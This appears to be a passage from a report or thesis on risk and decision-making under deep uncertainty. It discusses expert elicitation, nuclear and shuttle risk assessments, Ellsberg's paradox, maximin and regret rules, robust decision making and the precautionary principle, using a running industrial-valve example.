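In structured expert elicitation, the analyst tests experts before using their opinions. In a well-known version, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first answer questions to which the analyst already knows the answers. Suppose two specialists each give 90% ranges for ten such quantities. The first specialist's ranges contain the true value nine times and the second's only four times. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 7,000 attempts, so the second specialist's estimates get almost no weight. If the first specialist then puts f at 0.001 and the second at 0.03, the weighted average stays close to 0.001 and the owner should not buy the valve, whereas a plain average of 0.0155 would justify buying it.

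This works if the test questions resemble the real one. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, defended subjective probabilities with the example of horse races, where the final betting odds match the results remarkably well over the long run. But the bettors have seen many races. Lewis and colleagues expected very large errors only where nobody had any experience, and the engineers with the untried reaction are in that position.

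In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding used expert scoring to estimate the probability that a rocket fails. They sorted the root causes of past failures into a dozen categories, most of them human, and had experts score a programme on each. For a completed programme, the Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage, the method estimated a failure probability of 4.46%, while the actual failure rate was 6.67%. They considered this reasonable agreement, but found significant disparities in the scores for individual causes. One programme is a weak test, and a total can be nearly right because errors in its parts cancel.

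### Aven and the strength of knowledge

A degree of belief depends on what a person knows and assumes, so the same probability can rest on strong or weak knowledge. In one of Aven's examples, the maintenance department of an offshore oil platform puts the chance of a leak at 10%, based on historical data and the assumption that a new maintenance programme will work. The operations managers are worried because an ageing field produces more water and corrosive gas and needs more chemicals, all of which can damage the equipment, but the 10% estimate doesn't reflect their concern. Aven also imagines an analyst in the 1970s who gave offshore divers a 1% chance of later health problems because there were no strong signs of harm, though many divers later developed severe problems.

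Aven therefore defines risk as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them. Probability is an imperfect tool for expressing that uncertainty, so the analyst should also report how strong the knowledge behind it is. Aven and Roger Flage developed a scheme for rating that knowledge by whether the assumptions are reasonable, there are enough relevant data, experts agree, and experts understand the phenomenon. The valve's failure rate of 1 in 10 would score well after a hundred trials, while any figure for f would score badly on all four criteria.

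A poor score shows the owner which assumptions to check and where a safeguard shouldn't depend on the estimate being right. A score is also better than the usual disclaimer. Aven describes risk reports that mention uncertainty "associated with all elements in the analysis" but then don't take it into account.

A Bayesian can object that weak knowledge should already widen the distribution over f, so a separate grade counts the same doubt twice. The objection would hold if the distribution covered every doubt, but the maintenance department's 10% shows how an assumption can be left out of it. The vagueness of the grades is a harder problem to answer. The scheme has no rule for deciding whether an explosion once in 1,000 years, with weak knowledge, is worse than one in 500 years, with strong knowledge. Different analysts may also grade the same evidence differently, and someone who opposes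 a project can nearly always find a reason to call the knowledge weak. Aven accepts that no mechanical procedure exists for balancing such concerns, a problem he has also worked on with the economist Michael Jones-Lee.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full-scale PRA was the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes earlier attempts to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. In 1957 a government laboratory estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people, and the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to show that such accidents were extremely unlikely. In the 1960s one contractor could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. Another estimate ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. The commission's staff considered these figures useless.

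Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of nearly 60 experts who built fault trees and event trees for two reactors. They estimated that a reactor core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation, and that this figure was accurate to within a factor of 5.

The study met such heavy criticism that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation, asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis and colleagues approved of the method but couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, though they were certain that the error bounds were much too narrow. The data were sparse, and Rasmussen's team had extended results from two reactors to 98 others without allowing for the differences. Many of those reactors lacked an automatic pump shutdown that had cut one calculated meltdown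 probability tenfold. The team also overstated some risks by not accounting for operators who improvise during an accident.

The worst problem was common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards together, as when the maintenance crew cuts off both valves. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail to go in. If the rods fail independently, this is about 1 in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred affects all three, it is about 1 in a million. The team multiplied the two numbers and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind", and recommended reporting bounds where the data do not support a single number. They preferred a later NRC estimate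 for failure of the whole shutdown system. That estimate relied on operating experience, including a test that found a German reactor's shutdown system did not work, and was four to five times higher than the Reactor Safety Study's.

Bounds that are too narrow also distort the expected value. Rasmussen's team reported medians, which some readers took for averages. The team mostly used a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. If the 90% bounds are a factor of 5 above and below the median, the average is about 1.6 times the median. If the factor is 20, the average is about 5 times the median. Cost-benefit analysis uses the average, so an analyst who understates the uncertainty can understate the expected loss.

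In 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. It also said that it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, in a statement that the anti-nuclear group WISE International still quotes. The industry's defenders disputed the direction of the error more than its size. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concluded that the average was probably 12 times too high, but agreed that the error bars were too small, by a factor of 13.

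Later experience suggests that the estimate was too low. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, counted three accidents with core melting in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate and just inside the earlier study's bounds. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the predicted rate and well outside the bounds. Counting each of the three cores that melted at Fukushima separately would bring the overall rate to one in 3,000, also outside the bounds. Three accidents are too few to fix the rate precisely, and Chernobyl's design was very different from that of the American reactors in the study. Still, the comparison supports Lewis's complaint about the bounds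 and does not support the claim that the average was 12 times too high.

### The Space Shuttle

After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The managers' figure, which did not come from a probabilistic risk analysis, implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Yet 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or 1 in 25. NASA replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probability.

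The formal studies did better than the managers, but their estimates varied widely. Benjamin and colleagues show early estimates from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000, and a limited PRA from 1998 that gave 1 in 234. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) describes how NASA analysts later reassessed the programme using a full PRA model and the lessons of 30 years of flights. The analysts put the risk of losing the crew on the first flight at 1 in 12.

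This retrospective figure also comes from a model, so it doesn't prove the earlier ones wrong as a long flight record would. But it does fit the record, which shows one loss in the first 25 flights, Challenger on the 25th. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, one would expect two or three losses in that many flights, and the chance of having no more than one is about 27%.

Hamlin also found that the risk fell in steps. It hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and dropped only after accidents had exposed them. The risk also rose when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank, because more debris then hit the shuttle. Benjamin and colleagues estimated the increase at about 80%. Foam debris destroyed the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

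### Events missing from the model

Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before the Challenger flight the true risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have found at the time. Nearly all of the difference came from dangers that the Challenger and Columbia accidents later revealed. Risk analysts call this the completeness problem, because an event tree leaves out the probability of any sequence of events that the analysts did not include.

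Lewis and colleagues accepted that no tree can be complete. They argued that the analyst needs to show that the omitted branches add little to the risk, but they were divided on whether anyone could do so for a reactor. Some thought missing sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor at most. The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that the method could justify such confidence for so complex a system, and the accidents since then support his doubt. According to Benjamin and colleagues, Three Mile Island became a meltdown mainly because of inadequate control-room instruments, which the Reactor Safety Study had not considered, and Chernobyl followed from operator errors beyond the scope of existing analyses.

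Human errors are especially easy to leave out. In 1999 a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because somebody had entered one wrong number in the flight software. Williams and colleagues list the people who could have caught it, including software checkers who didn't understand what they were checking and launch staff who noticed something odd but didn't follow it up. No part was worn or broken, so counting component failures would not have revealed the danger. Troxell and colleagues complain more broadly that PRA favours what analysts can quantify over things that may matter just as much.

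One remedy is to use the history of similar projects to add a margin for risks the model has probably missed. Benjamin and colleagues found that the initial risk from all causes was about 10 times the risk from known causes for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which were developed in great haste, and about 3 times for the American Atlas. For the Delta rocket, which reused proven technology, the two risks were about equal. Multiplying the plant's original estimate of one explosion in 5,000 years by 3 or 10 would raise it to one in roughly 1,700 or 500 years. This correction is sensible for a new technology, but someone has to choose which past projects the technology resembles. The rocket engineers also discovered the missing causes largely through rocket failures, and needed about 40 flights to halve the risk.

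### Adversaries who adapt

A saboteur, unlike a relief valve, might study the plant's defences and look for a way around them. Aven argues that probability can't be interpreted as a frequency for such attacks. A true attack probability of 10% would mean that, in 1,000 situations with the same attackers and politics, they would strike in about 100. But whether they strike depends on their motives and plans, which aren't random draws from a population.

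Suppose intruders can enter the plant by a front gate, where guards miss 30% of them, or a back gate, where guards miss 20%. All past intruders used the front gate. An analyst who assumes they always will calculates that better guards there, who miss only 5%, would cut the success rate from 30% to 5%. But intruders who notice the change will use the back gate and succeed 20% of the time. The measure still helps, but less than half as much as the analyst predicted. LaTourrette and Willis met the same difficulty with border checks. An analyst can try to model the attackers' choices, but then needs to know what they want and how much they have found out.

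Rasmussen's team deliberately left sabotage out of the Reactor Safety Study. Lewis and colleagues approved, because nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence. The choice was reasonable, but the figure of one meltdown in 20,000 years therefore covers only accidents, and a reader could easily mistake it for the whole risk.

Norway's security agencies have debated whether to drop likelihood from risk assessments. A Norwegian standard from 2014 defines security risk by the threat to an asset and the asset's vulnerability, and intentionally omits how likely an attack is. Busmundrud, Maal and colleagues (2015), in *Tilnærminger til risikovurderinger for tilsiktede uønskede handlinger*, a study for the Norwegian Defence Estates Agency, compared this standard with an older one that includes likelihood. They concluded that some judgement of likelihood is unavoidable, and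 recommended recording how strong each expert's knowledge is. Their conclusion seems right, because an agency that can afford to protect only one of two equally vulnerable and valuable buildings has to judge which is the more likely target, even if it doesn't record that judgement.

### Ranking the weak points

Many practitioners reply that critics expect too much of the absolute probabilities, because a PRA is mainly useful for showing which weaknesses matter most. Lewis and colleagues, for example, advised against using the method to estimate absolute probabilities without adequate data, but wanted the NRC to use it much more to set priorities for research and inspection. Rasmussen's team had found that a faulty check-valve arrangement was the largest contributor to meltdown risk in one type of reactor, and by 1978 the affected plants had dealt with it.

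The team had also found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors contributed heavily to the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. Six months later, a routine disturbance at Three Mile Island, combined with a stuck-open valve and operator errors, led to a partial meltdown. Wellock credits the study with identifying the key weaknesses behind the accident, which restored the study's reputation.

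The plant example shows how analysts can rank safety measures even when they can't estimate the absolute risk. A second valve prevents 90% of explosions for $10,000 a year. Suppose a system that halves the chance of ignition would prevent 50% for the same money. The valve is the better buy whether the pressure passes its limit once in 20 years or once in 10,000, because f multiplies both results equally.

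Rankings can still be wrong if the analysis leaves out events. If the true risk before the Challenger flight was five times what a PRA would have found, about four-fifths of it came from causes the analysts would have overlooked or ranked too low. The plant's owner also can't use a ranking to decide whether either safeguard is worth $10,000 a year, since that still depends on f.

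## Can a decision be made rationally without probabilities?

If nobody can say how often the new reaction will cause an overpressure, the owner could try to choose without a value for f, using one of several rules that decision theorists have proposed. But an influential school of statisticians and economists thinks these rules are pointless, because anyone who chooses consistently is already acting on a probability, even if they don't write it down.

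### Savage's argument

Suppose someone offers the owner two bets. One pays $100 if the pressure passes its limit next year, and the other pays $100 if the owner draws a red ball from an urn of 1,000 balls. The owner will surely prefer the urn bet if 900 of the balls are red, and the plant bet if none are. At some number in between, the owner won't mind which bet they hold. If that number is 25, the owner is acting as though the probability of an overpressure were 2.5%, even if they insist that they have no idea what it is.

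The statistician Leonard Savage turned this thought into a theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He listed seven conditions that he believed people would want their choices to meet once they had thought about them. For example, a person should be able to rank any two options, and someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Another condition, the sure-thing principle, is that if two options give the same result in some circumstance, that shared result should not affect the choice between them. Savage proved that anyone who meets all seven conditions behaves as if they had a probability for every event and always chose the option with the highest expected utility. (Utility measures how much a person values an outcome, so expected utility allows for the fact that a second million dollars usually matters less than the first.)

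On this view, an owner who refuses the $10,000 valve is in effect betting that f is below the break-even frequency of 0.0056. A Bayesian would say that the owner should choose that probability deliberately rather than leave it implied by the decision.

The theorem doesn't determine which probability the owner should have, though. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) point out in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless can meet all of Savage's conditions and never change their mind. Savage also had doubts about how widely his theory applied. In a 1958 letter to the philosopher Karl Popper, quoted in Hansen's *Robust Policy Assessment and Intertemporal Valuation* (2026), he said he would adopt a good mathematical model of vagueness and indecision if he knew of one, but despaired of finding it.

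### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg (1961) argued that there is a whole class of choices in which sensible people would knowingly break Savage's conditions. In his best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player can bet on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn.

| Bet | Red ball (30) | Black ball (0 to 60) | Yellow ball (the rest of the 60) |
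|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

When a ball is drawn from an urn in which one third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions, most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Each time they pick the bet whose odds they know, 1 in 3 for red and 2 in 3 for "black or yellow". But no probability of drawing a black ball fits both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, under which making yellow a winning color in both bets should not change which bet a person prefers.

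Ellsberg tried the bets on some leading theorists of the time. Paul Samuelson kept to Savage's conditions, while Howard Raiffa tended to break them and felt guilty about it. Savage himself broke them and stood by his choices.

### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion. Raiffa tried to persuade people out of it with a coin flip. Package A is a bet on red if the coin lands heads and on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. Package B is a bet on black if the coin lands heads and on "red or yellow" if it lands tails. Someone with the usual preferences likes A's bet better than B's whichever way the coin lands. Yet whichever ball is drawn, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both offer an even chance of $100. Ellsberg replied that adding the coin changed the problem.

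Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue against ambiguity aversion using choices made in sequence. Suppose a player has picked "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", and a friend offers to look at the ball and say whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the choice is between black and red, and the player now prefers red. So a player who listens to the friend ends up with "red or yellow", the bet they had thought worse. To keep to the original plan, they have to turn down free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also construct a case in which such a player lets money they have spent and can't get back affect a later choice. In ordinary life, it is sensible to be suspicious of a bet with hidden odds, because whoever offers it may have rigged them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people misapply this habit to Ellsberg's urn,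 which nobody has rigged.

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, replies that the story about the friend tacitly assumes that the player expects to hear exactly "yellow" or "not yellow". A player who thinks the friend might say something else, or nothing, hasn't made a plan for "not yellow" alone, so a change of mind on hearing it isn't inconsistent. Hill proves that if the player does expect exactly one of those two reports, beliefs consistent with that expectation don't produce Ellsberg's pattern. On his account, ambiguity-averse people refuse information only when it would displace other information they expected to get. Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of Three Ain't Bad*, is more willing to accept the strange results as trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unknown.

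Hill's defence has a drawback. A laboratory trial of the reaction is normally designed to give one particular kind of answer, and an owner who plans around that answer would have to give up Ellsberg's pattern of choices to stay consistent.

Gilboa and colleagues defend caution more directly, by arguing that rationality requires more than consistency. They describe a health official who must decide whether to give newborn babies a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, in unknown numbers. They think it would be irrational for the official to pick a probability arbitrarily and then act as though it were known. A government would be irrational in the same way if it started a war because it assumed a 90% chance that another country would soon have nuclear weapons, when 20% would have been just as easy to defend. Decision-makers in these situations can instead choose a default,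 such as peace, or use a cautious rule, such as planning for the worst case. But defaults favour the status quo for no good reason, and worst-case planning violates the sure-thing principle. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that in some situations no choice is perfectly rational, though some are more rational than others.

This seems right for f, but not for the urn. Black and yellow differ only in name, so 1 in 3 is a well-founded estimate for each, and a player who pays to avoid the unknown colour is probably making a mistake. The reaction has no such symmetry, so two analysts who both try to be neutral about f can disagree widely without either making an error. The inconsistencies that Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe still matter, but more to a regulator who will license a hundred plants and learn from each than to an owner buying one valve.

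### Four rules and one valve

Suppose the reaction is corrosive, so a second valve that can withstand it costs $60,000 a year instead of $10,000. The engineers still agree only that f lies between 0.0001 and 0.05. The owner's yearly cost, including the expected loss from explosions and the price of any second valve, is then as follows.

| | If f = 0.0001 | If f = 0.05 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
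| No second valve | $200 | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Second valve | $60,020 | $70,000 | $59,820 |

C(a, f) is the expected yearly cost of option a when the true frequency is f. The cost rises steadily with f, so only the lowest and highest values of f matter for the rules below.

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced into statistics, tells the owner to make the worst case as good as possible. In terms of costs, the owner chooses the option with the smallest value of

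max over f of C(a, f).

The worst case is $100,000 without the second valve and $70,000 with it, so the owner buys it.

This depends on what "worst case" means. The calculation uses the worst expected cost, an approach economists call maxmin expected utility. If "worst case" instead means the worst possible outcome, the rule rejects the second valve. An explosion can happen with either option, and it costs $100 million without the valve and $100 million plus the price of the valve with it. Applied this way, maximin rejects every safety measure that makes a disaster less likely without ruling it out or making it less severe, which its supporters presumably don't intend.

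Savage himself proposed minimax regret in 1951. Regret is the difference between what an option costs and what the best option would have cost in the same circumstances:

R(a, f) = C(a, f) − min over b of C(b, f),

where b runs over all the options. The owner chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. If f is 0.0001, buying the valve wastes $59,820. If f is 0.05, going without it costs an extra $30,000. The owner following this rule doesn't buy it. Because regret depends on the best option available, a new option can reverse the ranking of two old ones even if nobody would choose the newcomer, which many theorists consider a serious defect.

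Alpha-maxmin, Farber's preferred rule, goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who proposed the idea in 1951. Ghirardato and Marinacci (2004), in *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, later gave a set of conditions under which a person's choices follow it. The owner picks the option with the smallest value of

α × max over f of C(a, f) + (1 − α) × min over f of C(a, f),

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the worst case. At α = 1 this is maximin. The second valve comes out ahead when 30,000 × α is greater than 59,820 × (1 − α), which means that α must be above about 0.67.

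A Bayesian owner who thought f must be either 0.0001 or 0.05, and who minimised expected cost, would buy the valve if they gave 0.05 a probability above the same 0.67. The weight α is supposed to express caution rather than belief, but for this valve an observer could not tell which of the two was behind the owner's choice. An owner who follows maximin likewise acts as though certain that f is 0.05. These rules differ from minimising expected cost when the options do worst in different circumstances, because α then gives weight to a different scenario for each option, which no single probability can do.

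The smooth ambiguity model keeps the Bayesian's weights but adds a dislike of relying on them. According to Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A smooth model of decision making under ambiguity*, a person prefers the option with the highest value of

E_μ[ φ( E_π[ u(a) ] ) ].

Each π in the formula is a probability model that the person takes seriously, such as one engineer's estimate of f. For each model, the person calculates the expected utility u of option a and applies the function φ to the result. They then average these values across the models, using their own weights μ. If φ is a straight line, this gives the same ranking as ordinary expected utility. If φ curves so that bad results count for more than good ones, options that do very badly under one model score worse relative to the others.

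Suppose the owner gives the two ends of the range equal weight, and that φ amounts to squaring each model's expected cost. A plain average of the expected costs is $50,100 without the second valve and $65,010 with it, so the owner would not buy it. After squaring, the two options are equivalent to certain costs of about $70,700 and $65,200, so the owner would buy it. The weight on f = 0.05 needed to justify the valve falls from 67% to 41%. As φ becomes more sharply curved, the model approaches maximin, which Klibanoff and colleagues describe as the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

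The smooth model therefore suits an owner who has weights but distrusts them, but not one who has no weights, because it requires a value for μ, which the engineers could not agree on.

### Robust decision making

The four rules do not all lead the owner to the same choice. Robust decision making (RDM), which Lempert and others developed at RAND, does not require anyone to pick a rule or a probability at the start. Analysts usually get everyone to agree on assumptions and then rank the options. In RDM, they take a proposed option and search for the assumptions under which it would fail. People debate the likelihood of those assumptions only at the end, if they still need to.

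Lempert divides the work into four steps. First, the decision-makers list their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then simulate each option in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions. In the third step, called scenario discovery, they look for the few conditions that best separate the futures where an option fails from those where it succeeds. Finally, everyone compares the trade-offs, and if somebody thinks of a new option that fixes a weakness, the analysts test that too.

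Lempert, Ryan Sriver and Klaus Keller used this method to advise the Port of Los Angeles, which upgrades its container terminals every few decades. Protecting a terminal against another metre or so of sea-level rise is fairly cheap during an upgrade and very expensive at any other time. The port wanted to know whether to add this protection at the next upgrade, in case of an extreme rise that nobody could predict with confidence.

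The researchers took the building costs and the discount rate as known, and used a probability distribution for well-understood causes of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of warming water. They treated the remaining five quantities as deeply uncertain because they had no good distribution for them. Two were the size and starting date of a possible abrupt acceleration in sea-level rise. The others were the growth in storm surges, the lifetime of the terminal, and the yearly chance of flooding at which future managers would replace it. The researchers picked 500 combinations of these quantities, spread across wide ranges. For each, they compared the cost of protecting the terminal now with the expected cost of having to replace it early.

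Protecting the terminal passed this test in about one-third of the 500 futures, and in a few it saved up to 20 times what it cost. The one-third depends on the ranges the researchers chose, so it is not a probability of success. The futures in which protection passed tended to have a rapid rise in sea level starting soon, much worse storms and a terminal that stayed in use for more than 50 years. The researchers calculated that protection was worth buying if the probability of this combination was more than about 7%.

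The researchers only then asked how likely the combination was. Two expert assessments implied a 14% to 16% chance of the required sea-level rise, which would bring the total to roughly two metres by 2100. For the combination to have a 7% probability, the other two conditions would need a joint probability of about 44% to 50%. (Lempert gives roughly 67%, which does not follow from his other figures.) The port had never kept a terminal for so long, and studies of the California coast did not support a high probability of such a large increase in storm surges. Lempert concluded that the port could reasonably leave this terminal unprotected. The answer might be different for the Alameda and Harry Bridges Crossing, one of three other facilities the researchers examined.

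This analysis applied a cost-benefit test to each future, although the test counted only the port's own money and not the wider costs to society. The 7% is a break-even probability. Unlike an ordinary break-even analysis, RDM can deal with several unknowns together. The plant's owner, for example, is unsure both of f and of how often a single fault would disable both valves. At $60,000 a year, the second valve never pays for itself if overpressures come less than about once in 30 years. Even at one every 20 years, it pays only if it cuts the share of overpressures in which no valve opens from 10% to less than 4%. (At exactly 4%, it saves 0.05 × (0.10 − 0.04) × 0.2 × $100 million = $60,000 a year, where 0.2 is the chance that the escaping gas ignites.) An owner who learns this may look for a different kind of safeguard, one that a careless maintenance crew can't switch off along with the existing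 valve.

The port's 7% threshold still depends on a hidden probability assumption. To calculate it, the researchers treated all the futures inside the favourable group as equally likely, and did the same for those outside it. Someone who judged the likelihoods differently could get a different threshold. This is less troubling than a guess at the start of an analysis, because the list of conditions stays the same even if the threshold changes.

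RDM also allows a compromise between expected value and minimax regret, where a decision-maker gives up some expected performance to lose less if the assumptions fail. Lempert sees this as a way to choose how much precaution to take. The method needs a model that links actions to results and more computing than an ordinary analysis, so he considers the extra effort unnecessary where the probabilities are sound. He also admits that it may not suit an agency that acts on delegated authority and wants a single ranking to limit its own discretion.

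There is little evidence that robust decision making (RDM) leads to better decisions. In one experiment that Lempert describes, people preferred a display of results across a range of probabilities to one based on a best estimate. In another, participants generally understood scenarios produced by RDM, but some experts found them harder to follow than traditional ones. Preferring or understanding a method doesn't necessarily lead people to make better decisions.

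### The precautionary principle

Governments have usually written caution into law less mathematically, through the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds it hard not to see this as a truism, since no reasonable rule requires full certainty before action. A group of mostly North American scientists and activists drew up a much stronger version, the Wingspread statement, in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the science is incomplete, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

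In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2002) objects that a strong principle of this kind forbids every option. Regulation and inaction both carry risks, so he calls a rule against creating risks "literally paralyzing". Suppose the new reaction makes a medicine. Running it might kill ten workers, and banning it might kill patients, so the principle rules out both. Sunstein thinks people believe the principle gives guidance only because they overlook some of the risks. For instance, they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and they tend to assume that nature is harmless unless people interfere with it.

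Sunstein later became more sympathetic to worst-case thinking. In *Maximin* (2020) he still considered maximin a bad rule for regulation in general, but accepted that it can make sense when the worst case is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities. He remained wary of using it where removing the danger would be extremely expensive or would mean giving up very large benefits.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner had proposed similar limits in 2006, borrowing from John Rawls. He argued that maximin applies only if there are no reliable probabilities, the alternatives to the cautious option could have unacceptable outcomes, and the decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that caution guarantees. The owner has no reliable probability for f but presumably cares about saving $59,820 a year if the optimist is right, so maximin is the wrong rule for the second valve under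 Gardiner's conditions. It would better suit a danger that could kill a whole town and that the owner could remove for a few thousand dollars.

Other philosophers answer the charge of paralysis by changing what the principle requires. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), adds a consistency test, under which a version of the principle cannot justify a precaution that the same version would forbid. If banning the medicine threatens lives as credibly as the reaction does, the principle no longer supports the ban.

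Persson (2016), in *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?*, reads the principle as a list of circumstances that call for more care than cost-benefit analysis would recommend. They include threats to things that monetary valuation tends to understate, such as health and the environment, and severe losses that can't be reversed or replaced. They also include cases where acting in time matters at least as much as being right, or where missing a real danger would be worse than a false alarm. His example is a pesticide that would kill a dangerous parasite but damage an ecosystem. The list ranks neither people nor nature above the other, so it calls for extra care with both without contradiction. This position is coherent, but it doesn't settle whether to spray, and a regulator with a fixed budget can't always do more for both.

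Stefánsson raises a deeper difficulty for anyone who wants a rule for choosing. He starts with a modest rule from the philosopher Martin Peterson: if two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, prefer the one that makes catastrophe less likely. Applying it doesn't require exact probabilities, only a judgement about which option is more likely to cause catastrophe. But the rule needs an exception for trivial risks, or the smallest increase in risk would outweigh any benefit. Stefánsson proves that, given fairly weak assumptions, each of the two obvious exceptions leads to problems.

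One exception is for small differences in risk. Suppose a regulator ignores any increase in the yearly chance of an explosion below 1 in 10,000, and a plant's owner proposes ten profitable changes that each add 1 in 20,000. The regulator should approve each change, because it brings a benefit for a negligible increase in risk. Together, however, the changes add 1 in 2,000. That is large enough for the rule to apply, so the regulator should prefer the original plant to the final one, which makes its preferences circular.

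The alternative is to ignore any risk below a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000 a year, ten plants that each have a 1 in 2,000 annual risk of exploding would all pass, even though the chance that at least one explodes in a given year is about 1 in 200. To avoid this, a regulator would have to assess every plant and policy it will ever deal with in a single exercise, which Stefánsson rightly says is not feasible.

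Defenders of the principle can reject one of his assumptions, and Steel accepts that the results show which parts of standard decision theory he has to give up. They can also restrict the principle to cases of complete ignorance, where the proofs do not apply because nobody can say even which of two options is more dangerous. The principle would then be useless for the valve decision, since both engineers agree that a second valve makes an explosion less likely.

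### Which scenarios count

Someone has to decide which scenarios to include before any of these rules can be used. The pessimist first expected an overpressure every 10 years, then settled on one every 20. If the pessimist had kept the first estimate, going without the second valve could have cost the owner an extra $120,000 a year, and minimax regret would have led to buying it. If the pessimist had instead settled on 0.03 a year, or about one every 33 years, the worst case would have been $60,000 a year without the second valve and $66,000 with it, and even maximin would have led to not buying it.

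Maximin is the most vulnerable to this problem, because one extreme scenario can determine the decision. If the losses have no credible upper limit, as in the dismal theorem, there is no worst case to compare. The obvious remedy is to leave out far-fetched scenarios, but deciding which ones are far-fetched comes close to judging their probability, which the owner was trying to avoid.

Hansen describes a more gradual method than including or excluding a scenario. The analyst starts from a baseline set of probabilities and looks for the alternative set that would give the worst outcome, subject to a penalty that grows as the alternative moves away from the baseline. A small penalty gives a very cautious decision, and a large one gives nearly the same decision as the baseline. The method can account for the possibility that all the models are wrong, as well as for doubt about which is best.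 Hansen leaves the right amount of caution open, and suggests trying several penalties and inspecting the worst-case probabilities that each implies. An owner who found that the valve was worth buying only if overpressures came every month could reasonably reject that much caution as excessive.

The analyst still has to choose the baseline and the penalty. For the plant, somebody must therefore be able to explain why one overpressure in 20 years is a serious possibility and one in 10 years no longer is. So far, only the engineer who changed the estimate could do that.

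## What is a contextual framework, and how have regulators used one?

Before the plant's owner can get an answer from any of these methods, somebody has to choose the scenarios, the decision rule and how cautious to be. A contextual framework is a procedure for making those choices openly. It specifies who makes the final judgement and how much weight the decision-makers give to cost-benefit analysis, probabilistic risk analysis and uncertainties that neither method captures.

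The idea of a "proper contextual framework", one that structures the uncertainties in a decision and gives them adequate weight, comes from Jones-Lee and Aven (2009), *The role of social cost–benefit analysis in societal decision-making under large uncertainties*. CBA is well established for safety investments whose effects people can predict accurately. When uncertainty is large, decision-makers usually turn to risk analysis, and it is less clear what CBA can add. After comparing the foundations of the two methods, Jones-Lee and Aven concluded that they are complementary inputs to a decision, and that CBA can be very useful even under large uncertainty if it is used within such a framework.

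Together, the two methods reduced the plant's decision to whether f, the yearly number of overpressures, is above the break-even value, but nobody knew whether it was. A framework might require the owner to buy the valve unless they can show that f is below that value, or it might have a safety regulator decide after hearing both engineers. The word "adequate" in the thesis is difficult because two people can accept the whole thesis and still disagree about how much weight the uncertainties deserve.

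### A cash depot beside a kindergarten

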